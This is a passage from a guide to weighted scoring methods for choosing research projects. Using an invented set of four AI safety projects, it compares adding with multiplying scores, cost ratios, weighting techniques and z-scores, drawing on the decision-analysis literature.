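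The argument for multiplying has several limits, which its author acknowledges. Some criteria don't need to be high together. For example, a very exciting book can be the best choice even if it isn't funny at all. Multiplying also doesn't work with negative scores, including z-scores, which are negative for every below-average option. Rescaling the scores so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 10 is also a mistake, because the worst option's total would be zero even if it were nearly as good as the others.

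### Three rankings of the same four projects

The table below applies the weighted sum, the weighted geometric mean and the plain ITN product to the invented example. The ITN product leaves out team fit and weights the other three criteria equally.

| Project | Weighted sum | Weighted geometric mean | ITN product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: truthful-reasoning test set | 6.35 | 6.22 | 168 |
| C: replication | 6.30 | 5.96 | 252 |
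| B: interpretability method | 6.00 | 5.17 | 108 |
| D: oversight theory | 5.60 | 5.24 | 224 |

The geometric mean moves D ahead of B. In the sum, B gains 0.80 on impact and 0.40 on fit but loses 0.50 on tractability and 0.30 on neglectedness, so it leads by 0.40. Under the geometric mean, B's advantages on impact and fit each multiply its score relative to D's by about 1.11. But B's tractability is half of D's, which multiplies its relative score by 0.84, and its lower neglectedness multiplies it by 0.96. B ends up about 1% behind.

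The same rule widens A's lead over C from 0.05 to 0.26. A scores 6 on impact to C's 4, which is 50% higher, while C scores 9 on tractability to A's 7, which is only 29% higher.

The ITN product changes the order much more, mostly because its criteria and weights differ from those in the group's own weighted table, not because it multiplies. Multiplying all four scores with equal weights gives C 1,764, A 1,344, D 672 and B 540. Equal weighting alone puts C ahead of A, because A's poor score for neglectedness now counts as much as its impact. Leaving out team fit then lifts D above A, since fit is A's best score and D's worst. Adding the three ITN scores gives C 20, D 19, and A and B 17 each, which is the same order as the ITN product apart from the tie.

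B's narrow defeat under the geometric mean is also fragile, because it depends on where zero sits on the scale. Adding one to every score would leave the gaps between the weighted sums unchanged, but the geometric means would become A 7.24, C 7.01, B 6.33 and D 6.30, putting B back in third place.

Multiplying therefore requires what Tofallis calls a ratio scale, on which zero means none of the quantity and 8 means twice as much as 4. Money and time are measured on ratio scales, but the tractability rubric in the previous section isn't one, because nobody designed its level 4 to mean twice the chance of success of level 2. Before multiplying, the group should replace each level with the chance of success it represents.

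Weights create a problem even when scores are multiplied. If impact means the value of success and tractability means the chance of success, a project's expected value is the unweighted product of the factors, so halving the chance should halve the expected value. In a weighted geometric mean with a weight of 0.25 on tractability, halving the chance lowers the result by only 16%. The formula penalizes B's low score more than the sum does, but much less than an expected value calculation would.

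### The case for adding

The main attraction of adding scores is that no single number can dominate the total. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Weighted Factor Model* calls this "sandboxing". In a cost-effectiveness estimate, a project that might affect an enormous number of beings can rank first even if it will almost certainly fail, because that one huge figure outweighs all the others. In a weighted sum, each criterion has a maximum, so impact can contribute at most 4 points out of 10 to the group's totals, however large someone expects it to be.

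This matters because the scores are guesses. A one-point mistake about tractability always moves the weighted sum by 0.25, but it moves the geometric mean more when the score is low. If project A's tractability should be 6 instead of 7, its geometric mean drops by 0.24, about the same as in the sum. If project B's should be 1 instead of 2, its geometric mean drops by 0.82. If it should be 3, the geometric mean rises by 0.55 and B comfortably overtakes D. A mistaken zero reduces a project's total to zero and rules it out. Researchers also know least about the bottom of the scale, because few people have tried things that look nearly impossible.

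So a group that multiplies scores is more likely to reject a good project because of one harsh score. Some people who use geometric means accept this objection and recommend the sum when the data are poor. One of them suggested that users can always adjust the weights to penalize low scores more or less, but this is only partly true of a sum. Raising the weight on tractability hurts B, but it also rewards C for being very easy, and no weight lets a single zero rule out a project.

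The usual objection to sandboxing is that one factor may dominate for a good reason. If one project really could help a thousand times as many people as another, a method that hides this is misleading. Charity Entrepreneurship supplements sandboxing with separate cost-effectiveness estimates, and expects the weighted factor model to have between a quarter and a half of the weight in its final decisions.

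Pannell and Gibson (2014), in *Testing metrics to prioritise environmental projects*, ran a simulation that helps show how much accuracy each rule loses in practice. Their benchmark formula multiplies the value of an environmental asset by the improvement a project would bring, the share of people who would adopt the new practices and the chance of success. It then discounts for delay and divides by cost. They took realistic ranges for these quantities from 129 real projects, most of them Australian. The simulation generated 100 random projects, funded the ones each rule ranked highest within a fixed budget, and repeated this 1,000 times.

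With perfect information, adding the quantities instead of multiplying them lost 23% of the possible benefits when the budget covered 2.5% of the cost of all projects, 7% when it covered 10%, and 2% when it covered 40%. Pannell and Gibson had chosen weights that favored adding. They then introduced random errors, with a standard deviation of 30%, into every estimate except cost. At the smallest budget, the errors increased the loss from zero to 13% for multiplying and from 23% to roughly 31% for adding. Bad data did increase the loss more for multiplying, as the defenders of adding expect, but multiplying still lost much less in total.

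The simulation measures how much value is lost by adding scores if value is a product of the factors, but it can't show that this is true of research. Errors of 30% are also small for AI safety, where two sensible people might put the chance that a new interpretability method works at 5% and 25%. The pattern across budgets is still useful. Choosing one of four projects is roughly comparable to the larger budgets, where adding lost only a few per cent. A group choosing one of forty ideas is closer to the 2.5% budget and has more to lose by adding.

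### What a ten-point scale hides

A deeper problem with sandboxing arises before the scores are added or multiplied. On a scale from 1 to 10, the best possible score is ten times the worst, but real differences are often much larger. For example, 80,000 Hours says global health gets about $300 billion a year, while efforts against factory farming get less than $100 million. That is a ratio of at least 3,000, which an ordinary ten-point scale can't represent. On 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale, the gap is about seven points.

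In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox studied a version of this problem in risk matrices, which are tables that turn ratings of a hazard's frequency and severity into a priority level. One fault, which he calls range compression, is that they can give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for instance fewer than 10%.

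A matrix can even reverse the true order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency. The one-ounce spill would count as negligible in severity and the ten-pound spill as marginal or critical, so the weekly leak would rank higher. Yet the other leak loses more than 52 pounds a week, over five times as much.

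Risk matrices have few categories, so a ten-point table should do better than Cox's figure. But eight2late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post, extends the point about range compression to any scoring method that sorts quantities into ranges. Cox also found that when frequent hazards tend to be mild, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. Research has a similar pattern, because the valuable problems that were easy are mostly solved. The four invented projects follow it exactly, since their order by impact is B, D, A, C and their order by tractability is the reverse.

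The meaning of an impact score can matter more than the choice between adding and multiplying. We can multiply the chances of success behind the group's tractability levels by impact in two ways. The first treats impact scores as proportional to value. The second treats every two points as a factor of ten and sets C's impact to 1.

| Project | Impact score | Chance of success | Expected impact, proportional scores | Expected impact, two points mean ten times |
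|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: truthful-reasoning test set | 6 | 75% | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| C: replication | 4 | 85% | 3.4 | 0.85 |
| D: oversight theory | 7 | 35% | 2.45 | 11 |
| B: interpretability method | 9 | 10% | 0.9 | 32 |

Both columns use multiplication, but they give very different results for B. B is a poor bet if a 9 means one and a half times the value of a 6, but it is the best project on the list, despite its 90% chance of failure, if a 9 means about 32 times the value. So multiplying doesn't inherently put long shots at a disadvantage. Three people who have never discussed what their impact scores mean could easily be using both interpretations without noticing, and they should settle this before arguing about formulas.

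### Multiplying within an effect and adding across effects

Much of the dispute goes away once the group separates criteria that are parts of one effect, such as the value of a result and the chance of getting it, from criteria that are different effects, such as the result itself and the skills the team gains along the way. A commenter on the 2024 argument for the geometric mean proposed multiplying the parts within each effect, then adding the effects.

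He argues that nobody can say how many years of healthy life equal a percentage point of success, so a weighted sum of the two has no clear meaning, whereas their product is an expected number of years. The factors in such a product usually need no weights. Weights make sense when someone has estimated the same factor in several ways and wants to average the estimates.

Impact, tractability and neglectedness, as the Cooperative AI Foundation defines them, can be multiplied to estimate the difference a project would make. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also multiplies ratings in its survey of research priorities.

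Learning works differently. If project B fails, the three researchers will still have learned a lot about interpretability. Multiplying that benefit by B's 10% chance of success would wrongly wipe out most of it. Using the proportional impact scores and leaving neglectedness aside, suppose the group values the learning from B at 1.5 and from A at 0.5 in the same units, and expects B to do harm worth 0.3 by speeding up AI capabilities. Then:

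- Project A: 6 × 0.75 + 0.5 = 5.0
- Project B: 9 × 0.10 + 1.5 − 0.3 = 2.1

B is still behind, but by much less than when only the direct effect is counted (4.5 to 0.9). The model can also include harm as a term to subtract, which a geometric mean can't.

The hard part is putting the effects in the same units. Someone has to decide that a given amount of learning is worth, say, 1.5 points of research impact, and that judgment is still a weight. But it compares two things people might actually want, which is easier than judging how much a chance of success matters compared with impact in general. The model also takes longer to build, and projects that work in very different ways may need different versions of it. At some point, the model becomes a cost-effectiveness estimate.

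### Why cost should usually divide the value

Weighted factor models tend to include labor as one more column, with high scores for projects that need little of it. Suppose one project has a value of 8 and takes 12 person-months, while another has a value of 5 and takes 3. The group gives the first a labor score of 2 and the second an 8, and weights labor at 0.20 and value at 0.80. The first project gets 0.80 × 8 + 0.20 × 2 = 6.8 and the second gets 0.80 × 5 + 0.20 × 8 = 5.6, so the first ranks higher even though it takes four times the labor.

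Dividing value by person-months reverses the ranking, since the first project produces 0.67 units of value per person-month and the second produces 1.67. If the group can find more projects like the second, it could complete four of them in 12 person-months, for a total value of 20 instead of 8. Adding the scores doesn't account for this because it counts a low time requirement as a benefit in itself, when the benefit comes from using the saved months for other projects.

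Pannell Discussions' *Ranking environmental projects 2* (2013) makes dividing benefits by costs the first principle for ranking projects under a limited budget. In Pannell and Gibson's simulation, leaving cost out of an otherwise correct formula lost 35% of the benefits at the smallest budget and 9% at the largest, more than was lost by adding scores instead of multiplying them. The loss was so large because project costs varied widely, with a standard deviation greater than their mean of $6.7 million. In the invented example, each project would occupy all three researchers for the same six months, so dividing by cost would not change the ranking.

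Putting the ratio into a weighted sum afterwards doesn't work either. Pannell Discussions describes an organisation that insisted on adding value for money to scores for logical consistency and successful delivery, when multiplying them would have done less harm. The logic and delivery scores almost entirely decided the ranking of small projects and had no effect on the ranking of large ones.

Division is valid only under two conditions, and research groups can easily break both. One is that the value has a true zero, meaning a level at which the project would deserve no investment. A weighted sum of rubric scores rarely has a true zero, so the ratios between sums change when every score goes up by one.

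The other condition is that the saved time has a good use. The Government Analysis Function allows ranking by benefit-cost ratio when an organisation is filling a budget with many projects, but warns against it when choosing a single option. If the group can do only one project and would waste the nine months it saved, the project with a value of 8 is better. The group should then leave the time required out of the scores and ask whether three more units of value are worth nine more person-months. The answer depends on what else they would do with the time, and most researchers have plenty of other ideas.

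### Choosing a rule

For each criterion, the group can ask how much of the project's value would remain if the project scored zero on that criterion. If nothing would remain, the criterion is a factor and the group should multiply by its score. If the rest of the value would remain, the criterion describes a separate effect and the group should add its score. The group divides by time and money whenever it could spend them on something else.

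By this test, impact and tractability are factors of the direct effect. So is neglectedness, if zero means that someone else is certain to do the same work just as soon. Learning and harm are separate effects. Team fit is a factor if it means how much these three people raise or lower the chance of success, but they should add it if it means how much they would enjoy the work.

Tofallis offers a way to choose between adding and multiplying that doesn't depend on theory. You pick two criteria and ask how many points of one you would give up for a point of the other, and whether that rate would stay the same across the whole range of both. If it would for every criterion, adding is appropriate. If the percentage rate is constant instead, so that you would always give up, say, 2% of one for a 1% gain in the other, multiplying is appropriate. If neither rate is constant, neither formula strictly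 applies.

A group that should multiply its scores may be unable to, because the scores have no true zero and nobody is willing to replace them with estimates in real units. It can then use the weighted sum as a rough approximation, provided it first removes every project with a score so low that high scores elsewhere couldn't make up for it. The approximation is reasonable if the remaining scores are close together, but poor if they vary widely, such as from 2 to 9.

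Calculating the geometric mean as well as the sum takes one extra spreadsheet column. In the invented example, A ranks first under both rules, so a group that will do only one project can ignore the swap between B and D. If the two rules put different projects first, the group should find the low score that caused the difference and check it next.

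## Setting the weights

A group usually needs weights whether it adds or multiplies its scores, and the invented example has used 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.20 without giving a reason for them. Most groups set weights by asking how important each criterion is. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a British government note for policy analysts, uses the purchase of a family car to explain why this is a mistake. If all the cars under consideration are about equally safe, safety can't help the buyer choose, so its weight should be low even though safety is important. The Government Analysis Function calls weighting by importance alone "simple weighting" and rejects it as invalid. Parnell and Trainor (2009), writing for systems engineers, report that many analysts who don't know the mathematics use it.

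### Importance depends on the range

Whether impact matters more than tractability depends on how much of each you are comparing. An increase from 4 to 5 in a project's impact score may well matter less than an increase from 2 to 9 in its tractability score.

How much damage the vague question does depends on the scale. On a fixed scale, such as the tractability rubric, the ends stay where they are whatever the options, so a small difference stays small. On a local scale, the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 10, so even a trivial difference fills the whole scale. A group that stretches its scores in this way has to change its weights too. If criterion j has weight wⱼ on the fixed scale and the options' scores on it span rⱼ points, its weight on the local scale should be

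Wⱼ = wⱼrⱼ ÷ (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ)

| Criterion | Worst to best score | Fixed-scale weight | Weight × range | Local-scale weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 4 to 9 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.37 |
| Tractability | 2 to 9 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.33 |
| Team fit | 3 to 8 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Neglectedness | 4 to 8 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

The four projects keep their order with the adjusted weights. If the three researchers stretch the scores but keep the old weights, project B comes first with 5.55, ahead of A with 5.39, C with 5.23 and D with 4.61. B gains because it scores worst on tractability, which has the widest range and so loses the most influence when every range becomes equal.

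### People adjust too little

Experiments suggest that people don't make this correction well on their own. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the range of outcomes and found that people changed their weights less than the theory requires. The bias was larger when people stated the weights directly than when the researchers inferred them by regression. Von Nitzsch and Weber also devised an index that is 1 when someone fully adjusts a weight for a change in range and 0 when they don't adjust it at all. The index averaged 0.34 in their results, according to the review in Monat (2009), *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*.

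The method used to ask people for weights makes a large difference. Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three methods experimentally. Direct ratings of importance scored 0.12 on the index. Swing weighting, which asks about the move from worst to best on each criterion, scored 0.62. Trade-off questions, which ask how much of one criterion people would give up for a stated gain on another, scored between 0.63 and 0.78. Fischer's explanation is that people take the range into account to the extent that the task makes them compare differences in value across criteria.

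Monat also describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron, five of which found no sensitivity to range. The exception used arbitrary scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which the participants couldn't relate to anything they knew. One reading is that people normally use a range they already know. For example, when asked how important price is, they think of the car prices they have seen before rather than the prices of the three cars in front of them.

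That reading leads Monat to blame the local scale. In his example, an Accord costs $16,100, a Saturn $16,000 and a Cavalier $15,900, and the buyer gives price a weight of 0.70. The Accord is the best car in every other respect. The local scale gives the Accord 0 for price and the Cavalier 10, so the Cavalier wins because of a $200 difference. The Cavalier still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94, if the buyer adjusts the weights as successfully as Fischer's participants did with swing weighting. If $20,000 counts as 0 and $12,000 as 10, all three cars score about 5 for price and the Accord wins easily.

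Monat tested his remedy, fixed scales with plain importance weights, on 42 students and staff at his university. The Accord came first and the Cavalier last for all of them. With swing weights on local scales, the Accord still came first for 41, but for six the Cavalier ranked above the Saturn, which was at least as good in everything but a $100 difference in price. Two thirds preferred giving importance weights. Monat chose cases where local scales do badly and decided in advance what the right answers were, so the experiment isn't a fair comparison of the methods, but it does support keeping scores on a fixed rubric. The three researchers have such a rubric for tractability, but they have never written down what 0 and 10 mean for impact, so the question "how important is impact?" still doesn't refer to a definite range.

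### Dividing 100 points

The quickest method is to have each person divide 100 points among the criteria, then average the points for each criterion and divide by 100. The group's original weights could have come from averages of 40, 25, 15 and 20 points. The task is easy to understand and takes five minutes, and because the points are limited, nobody can rate every criterion as very important.

It is still a direct rating of importance, the kind that scored 0.12 in Fischer's experiments. People also tend to start from an even division, as Jacobi and Hobbs conjectured. Printing the meaning of 0 and 10 beside each criterion should help. For tractability, the points would then reflect the importance of moving from "nobody can name a first experiment" to "a trial run has already reproduced one of the main results". If the group can't describe both ends of a criterion's scale, it isn't ready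 to assign points to that criterion.

### Swing weighting

Swing weighting asks what it is worth to move each criterion from its worst to its best level among the actual options. For the three researchers, it works like this:

1. They imagine a project with the worst score on every criterion: 4 for impact, 2 for tractability, 4 for neglectedness and 3 for fit.
2. They may raise one criterion to its best level. The one they choose gets 100 points.
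3. They choose which to raise next, and so on, until they have ranked all four swings.
4. They rate each remaining swing against the first. A swing worth half as much gets 50.

The ranking comes before the rating because, according to the Government Analysis Function, people who are asked again give much the same order but less consistent direct ratings.

Suppose the researchers raise tractability first, because going from 2 to 9 lifts the chance of success from 10% to 85%. They rate that swing 100, the impact swing 90, fit 40 and neglectedness 30. Each rating covers a whole swing, so they divide it by the criterion's score range to use it with the existing scores. Impact is worth 90 ÷ 5 = 18 per point, tractability 100 ÷ 7 = 14.3, fit 40 ÷ 5 = 8 and neglectedness 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5. Dividing these values by their sum gives weights of 0.38, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.16. Project C now leads with 6.47, followed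 by A with 6.32, B with 5.77 and D with 5.59.

Under the original weights, the impact swing was worth 2.00 and the tractability swing 1.75. When asked to compare the swings directly, the group ranked the tractability swing higher. It probably hadn't noticed that its projects differ more in tractability than in any other criterion.

Groups can do the exercise with cards on a table, as in *Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020). The paper's framework compares improvements from "average" to "top 10%" instead of from worst to best. It uses swing weighting mainly because the method needs few pairwise comparisons and non-experts can follow it.

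When two criteria multiply, no single pair of weights is right, because the gain from improving one depends on the level of the other. Suppose impact scores are proportional to value, as in one of the earlier tables. For a project with the worst score on both criteria, raising tractability from 0.10 to 0.85 adds 4 × (0.85 − 0.10) = 3.0 units of expected impact, while raising impact from 4 to 9 adds only 5 × 0.10 = 0.5. If the other criterion is already at its best, the gains are 6.75 and 4.25. The tractability swing is therefore worth six times the impact swing in the first case and about 1.6 times in the second. This is another reason to combine the two criteria into expected impact before setting weights.

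### Comparing criteria in pairs

Another method takes the criteria two at a time and asks how many times as much one is worth as the other. The best-known version is Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process. The comparison needs a range here too, so the researchers compare moves of the same number of points on each rubric. Suppose they give these answers, where each number is the row's value divided by the column's:

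| | Impact | Tractability | Team fit | Neglectedness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Tractability | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Team fit | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Neglectedness | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |

Each criterion's weight is the geometric mean of its row divided by the sum of the four means. For impact, the geometric mean is (1 × 2 × 2 × 3)^¼ = 1.86, and dividing it by 4.34 gives a weight of 0.43.

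The group made six comparisons, although three would have been enough to fix four weights, and the extra answers revealed an inconsistency. The researchers said they value tractability as much as fit and twice as much as neglectedness. That implies they value fit twice as much as neglectedness, but they rated those two equal. They can now discuss which answer they meant. Some tools let people choose between "equal", "moderate" and "strong" preference and work out the numbers for them. The Government Analysis Function warns that such techniques take longer and that the resulting weights are harder to explain. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from six for four criteria to 28 for eight, but for four criteria the consistency check is probably worth ten minutes.

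### Weights from a ranking alone

People who can't agree on numbers can often agree on an order. Edwards and Barron (1994), in *SMARTS and SMARTER*, proposed turning the order directly into rank-order centroid weights. With n criteria, the k-th most valuable gets

wₖ = (1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n)

For four criteria, the top weight is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ÷ 4 = 0.521, and the others are 0.271, 0.146 and 0.063. These weights are the average of all the sets of weights that respect the order, so they are a natural choice for someone who knows only the order. With the criteria ranked impact, tractability, fit, neglectedness, A scores 6.44, B 6.33, C 5.98 and D 5.67. B, the long shot, moves up to second because impact now has more than half of the weight.

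People's actual weights are less lopsided than the centroid's. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compares eight formulas for turning ranks into weights with a large sample of weights that people gave in real decisions. The centroid does well in simulations but matched these weights relatively poorly. The sum reciprocal method was the closest on average. It gives the k-th of n criteria a weight proportional to 1/k + (n + 1 − k)/n, so four criteria get weights of 0.436, 0.273, 0.182 and 0.109. The older rank-sum method, which weights four criteria in the proportions 4, 3, 2 and 1, generally did next best. A small group could use either method, but it should rank swings or equal moves on the rubrics, because a ranking by importance alone doesn't account for the range, and neither does a rating.

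Finally, a group can skip the question and weight everything equally. The table compares all the methods on the same scores.

| Method | Impact | Tractability | Neglectedness | Fit | A | C | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 6.35 | 6.30 | 6.00 | 5.60 |
| Swing weighting | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 6.32 | 6.47 | 5.77 | 5.59 |
| Pairs | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 6.32 | 6.17 | 6.17 | 5.68 |
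| Rank-order centroid | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 6.44 | 5.98 | 6.33 | 5.67 |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 6.42 | 6.24 | 6.04 | 5.56 |
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 6.75 | 5.50 | 5.50 |

### Hidden weight and z-scores

A criterion's influence on the ranking depends on both its assigned weight and how widely its scores spread. Charity Entrepreneurship describes a scorer whose marks for scale vary a lot, with frequent sevens and eights, while nearly all the marks for tractability are four or five. Even if the scorer thinks tractability matters more, scale decides the ranking. The wider spread causes this, since high marks alone wouldn't change the order.

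In the invented example, the standard deviation of the scores is 1.80 for impact, 2.69 for tractability, 1.48 for neglectedness and 1.92 for fit. Multiplying each standard deviation by the factor's weight gives a rough measure of that factor's influence. Tractability has a stated weight of 25% but about 34% of the influence, while impact has a stated weight of 40% but about 36% of the influence.

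The group can give every column the same spread by converting the scores to z-scores, which means subtracting the column's average from each score and dividing by the column's standard deviation. Project B's 9 for impact becomes (9 − 6.5) ÷ 1.80 = 1.39, and its 2 for tractability becomes (2 − 5.5) ÷ 2.69 = −1.30. With the original weights, the totals are B 0.13, A 0.03, C −0.02 and D −0.14, so B moves from third in the original table to first.

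That is a correction if the spread came from habit, with someone giving extreme marks for tractability and cautious ones for impact. Z-scores also let a group combine columns in different units, such as dollars and marks out of ten, which is a large part of their appeal to Charity Entrepreneurship. But the tractability rubric has levels that people can check, and if the projects really do run from 2 to 9, the wide spread is information that z-scores remove. Z-scores are also another local scale, so they bring back the problem Monat described. Suppose three projects score 8 on a criterion and the fourth scores 9. That one-point gap becomes 2.3 standard deviations, almost as large as the 2.6 between tractability scores of 2 and 9.

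Another drawback of z-scores is that every score depends on which options are in the table. Suppose someone adds a project E that scores 0 for impact, 5 for tractability, 6 for neglectedness and 6 for fit. C beats it on all four criteria, so nobody would choose it. But its zero widens the spread of the impact scores, which shrinks B's advantage there. The new z-score totals are 0.45 for C, 0.28 for A and 0.03 for B, so B drops from first place to third. In the ordinary weighted sum, E would get 3.35 and the other totals would stay the same. Z-scores also rule out the geometric mean.

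Z-scores therefore suit a longlist of forty ideas scored quickly and in mixed units, where one odd entry changes little. For four projects scored on written rubrics, the group should leave the scores as they are.

### Dawes and the case for equal weights

Some evidence suggests that the effort of setting weights is often wasted. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes distinguished proper from improper linear models. In a proper model, a statistician fits the weights to past data so that the weighted sum predicts an outcome as well as possible. In an improper model, the weights come from somewhere else, such as intuition, an even split or a random number generator.

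Dawes reported five comparisons that he had compiled with Bernard Corrigan:

- **Psychiatric diagnosis.** Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used 11 scores from a personality test to predict whether doctors would diagnose each of 861 patients as neurotic or psychotic.
- **Grades, judged in Illinois.** Eighty students predicted the first-year grades of 90 other graduate students from ten variables, including test scores and ratings by peers.
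- **Grades, judged in Oregon.** Forty-one students at another university made predictions for the same 90 people.
- **Faculty ratings.** The outcome was how lecturers at the University of Oregon later rated 111 graduate students. The predictors were a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college, and the human judges were the admissions committee.
- **Ellipses.** People estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness. The experimenters had set the true values with a formula that multiplied these features in pairs and added the products.

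Dawes and Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each example, fixing only the direction of each variable so that higher always meant better. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes.

| Example | Human judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new data | Fitted weights, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
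| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

The "model of the judges" is a weighted sum fitted to the judges' own predictions. It beat the judges every time, and researchers had thought this was because it captured the judges' expertise without their day-to-day inconsistency. But the random weights did about as well on average, which undermines that explanation. The judges mostly contributed the choice of variables and the knowledge of whether higher or lower values of each were better.

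Equal weights beat the judges, their models and the average random model in all five examples. They also beat fitted weights on new data in three of the four examples where a figure is available. Fitted weights always perform best on the data used to fit them, but with few cases they partly fit noise. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per variable to do better than equal ones. Fitted weights clearly did better on the psychiatric data, which had 78 cases per variable, while the grades data had only nine.

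The admissions comparison is weaker than it looks. The committee's rating scale changed, so the judges' figure covers only 23 of the 111 students. A much larger literature compares formulas with experts in general. For setting weights, the relevant lesson is that weights anywhere near the best ones give almost the same predictions. Dawes calls this a flat maximum, a term he borrows from von Winterfeldt and Edwards. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80.

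Dawes insists on standardising the variables before weighting them equally, since adding a test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 would leave grades with almost no influence. This is less of a problem for scores on comparable 0–10 rubrics. Dawes also defends improper models for cases where nobody can measure the outcome. Groups choosing research projects are usually in this position, and they have no dataset of 80 finished alignment projects with agreed impact scores to fit weights to.

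### When criteria pull against each other

Equal weights do well in data like Dawes's because the variables tend to rise together. A student with good grades usually has good test scores, so moving weight from one to the other replaces a high number with another high number. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, worked out how much this matters. Suppose two standardised criteria have correlation r and a person's true weights are w and 1 − w. The correlation between the true totals and the equally weighted totals is

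ρ = √[ ((1 + r)/2) ÷ (1 − 2w(1 − w)(1 − r)) ]

Suppose the true weights on two factors are 0.75 and 0.25. The correlation ρ between equal-weighted and true-weighted scores is 0.96 when the correlation r between the factors is 0.5, and 0.89 when r is 0. If r is −0.93, ρ drops to about 0.36, and equal weights reflect the person's preferences poorly.

Dropping dominated options tends to create strong negative correlations between attributes, because each option left is better than its rivals at something and worse at something else. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, demonstrate this with eight imaginary cars that have random scores on four attributes. Across all eight cars, every pair of attributes correlates positively. After the four dominated cars are removed, one pair correlates at −0.89. A buyer whose true weights are 0.4, 0.4,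 0.1 and 0.1 would value the best remaining car at 78.7. Using equal weights, the buyer would choose a different car, which the true weights value at 65.1, a loss of 17%.

The four research projects are a severe case, since none dominates another and impact and tractability correlate at −0.98. Five of the six pairs of criteria correlate negatively, and the average correlation is −0.30, close to −0.33, the minimum possible with four criteria. The example is invented, but the pattern is plausible for real research. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Expert Survey* (2025), which ranks areas of AI reliability and security research, acknowledges that some directions may have high impact but little chance of usable results within two years.

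Real decisions show the same effect. Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, reanalysed a rating system that the Automobile Club of Southern California had used to score 24 cars on 11 attributes, and found that different cars ranked first under different weighting schemes. McClelland reports that, under the club's own weights, the best car scored 68 points and the car that ranked first under equal weights scored 59.

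Dawes and McClelland drew different lessons from the same case. In 1974, the Denver police wanted a bullet more likely to stop an attacker, and opponents feared worse injuries. The psychologists Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts rate the bullets on separate criteria. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the criteria equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use, and the city council accepted it. Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights. McClelland reexamined the ratings of 80 bullets on stopping power and injury and found that only three could rank first in a weighted sum, whatever the weights. The bullet that ranked first under equal weights was a compromise between two extremes. For someone whose true weight on stopping power was 0.7, it had only 65% of the value of the best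 choice.

Both seem right about different things. Scoring the criteria separately let the city drop a bullet that was worse on both, and any sensible weights would also have ruled it out. The choice among the last three depended on values, and equal weights settled it only because the parties were willing to accept them.

Even so, a group does not necessarily need precise weights. Stillwell and Edwards describe an unpublished simulation by David Seaver with 1,000 options, of which 100 were undominated. The true weights were in the proportions 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1. Among the undominated options, equal weights gave totals that correlated with the true totals at only 0.51. Weights of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which are in the right order but far from the true proportions, raised the correlation to 0.96. McClelland reached a similar conclusion for two criteria with a moderate trade-off. If the true weight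 was 0.25, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 secured at least 95% of the possible value, while reversing the two weights lost 40%.

So the three researchers need to agree on whether a point of impact should count for more than a point of tractability, but not on whether impact's weight should be 0.40 or 0.45. With centroid weights, A beats C by 6.44 to 5.98 if impact is ranked first, but C beats A by 7.23 to 6.69 if tractability is ranked first and impact second.

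## Who scores, for how long, and how far raters agree

So far the three researchers have shared a single set of scores. In practice each would fill in 16 cells (four projects on four criteria), making 48 scores in total, and the three sets would differ. How they collect the scores affects which differences they notice, and the larger the differences, the less they can learn from the totals.

### Scoring alone before talking

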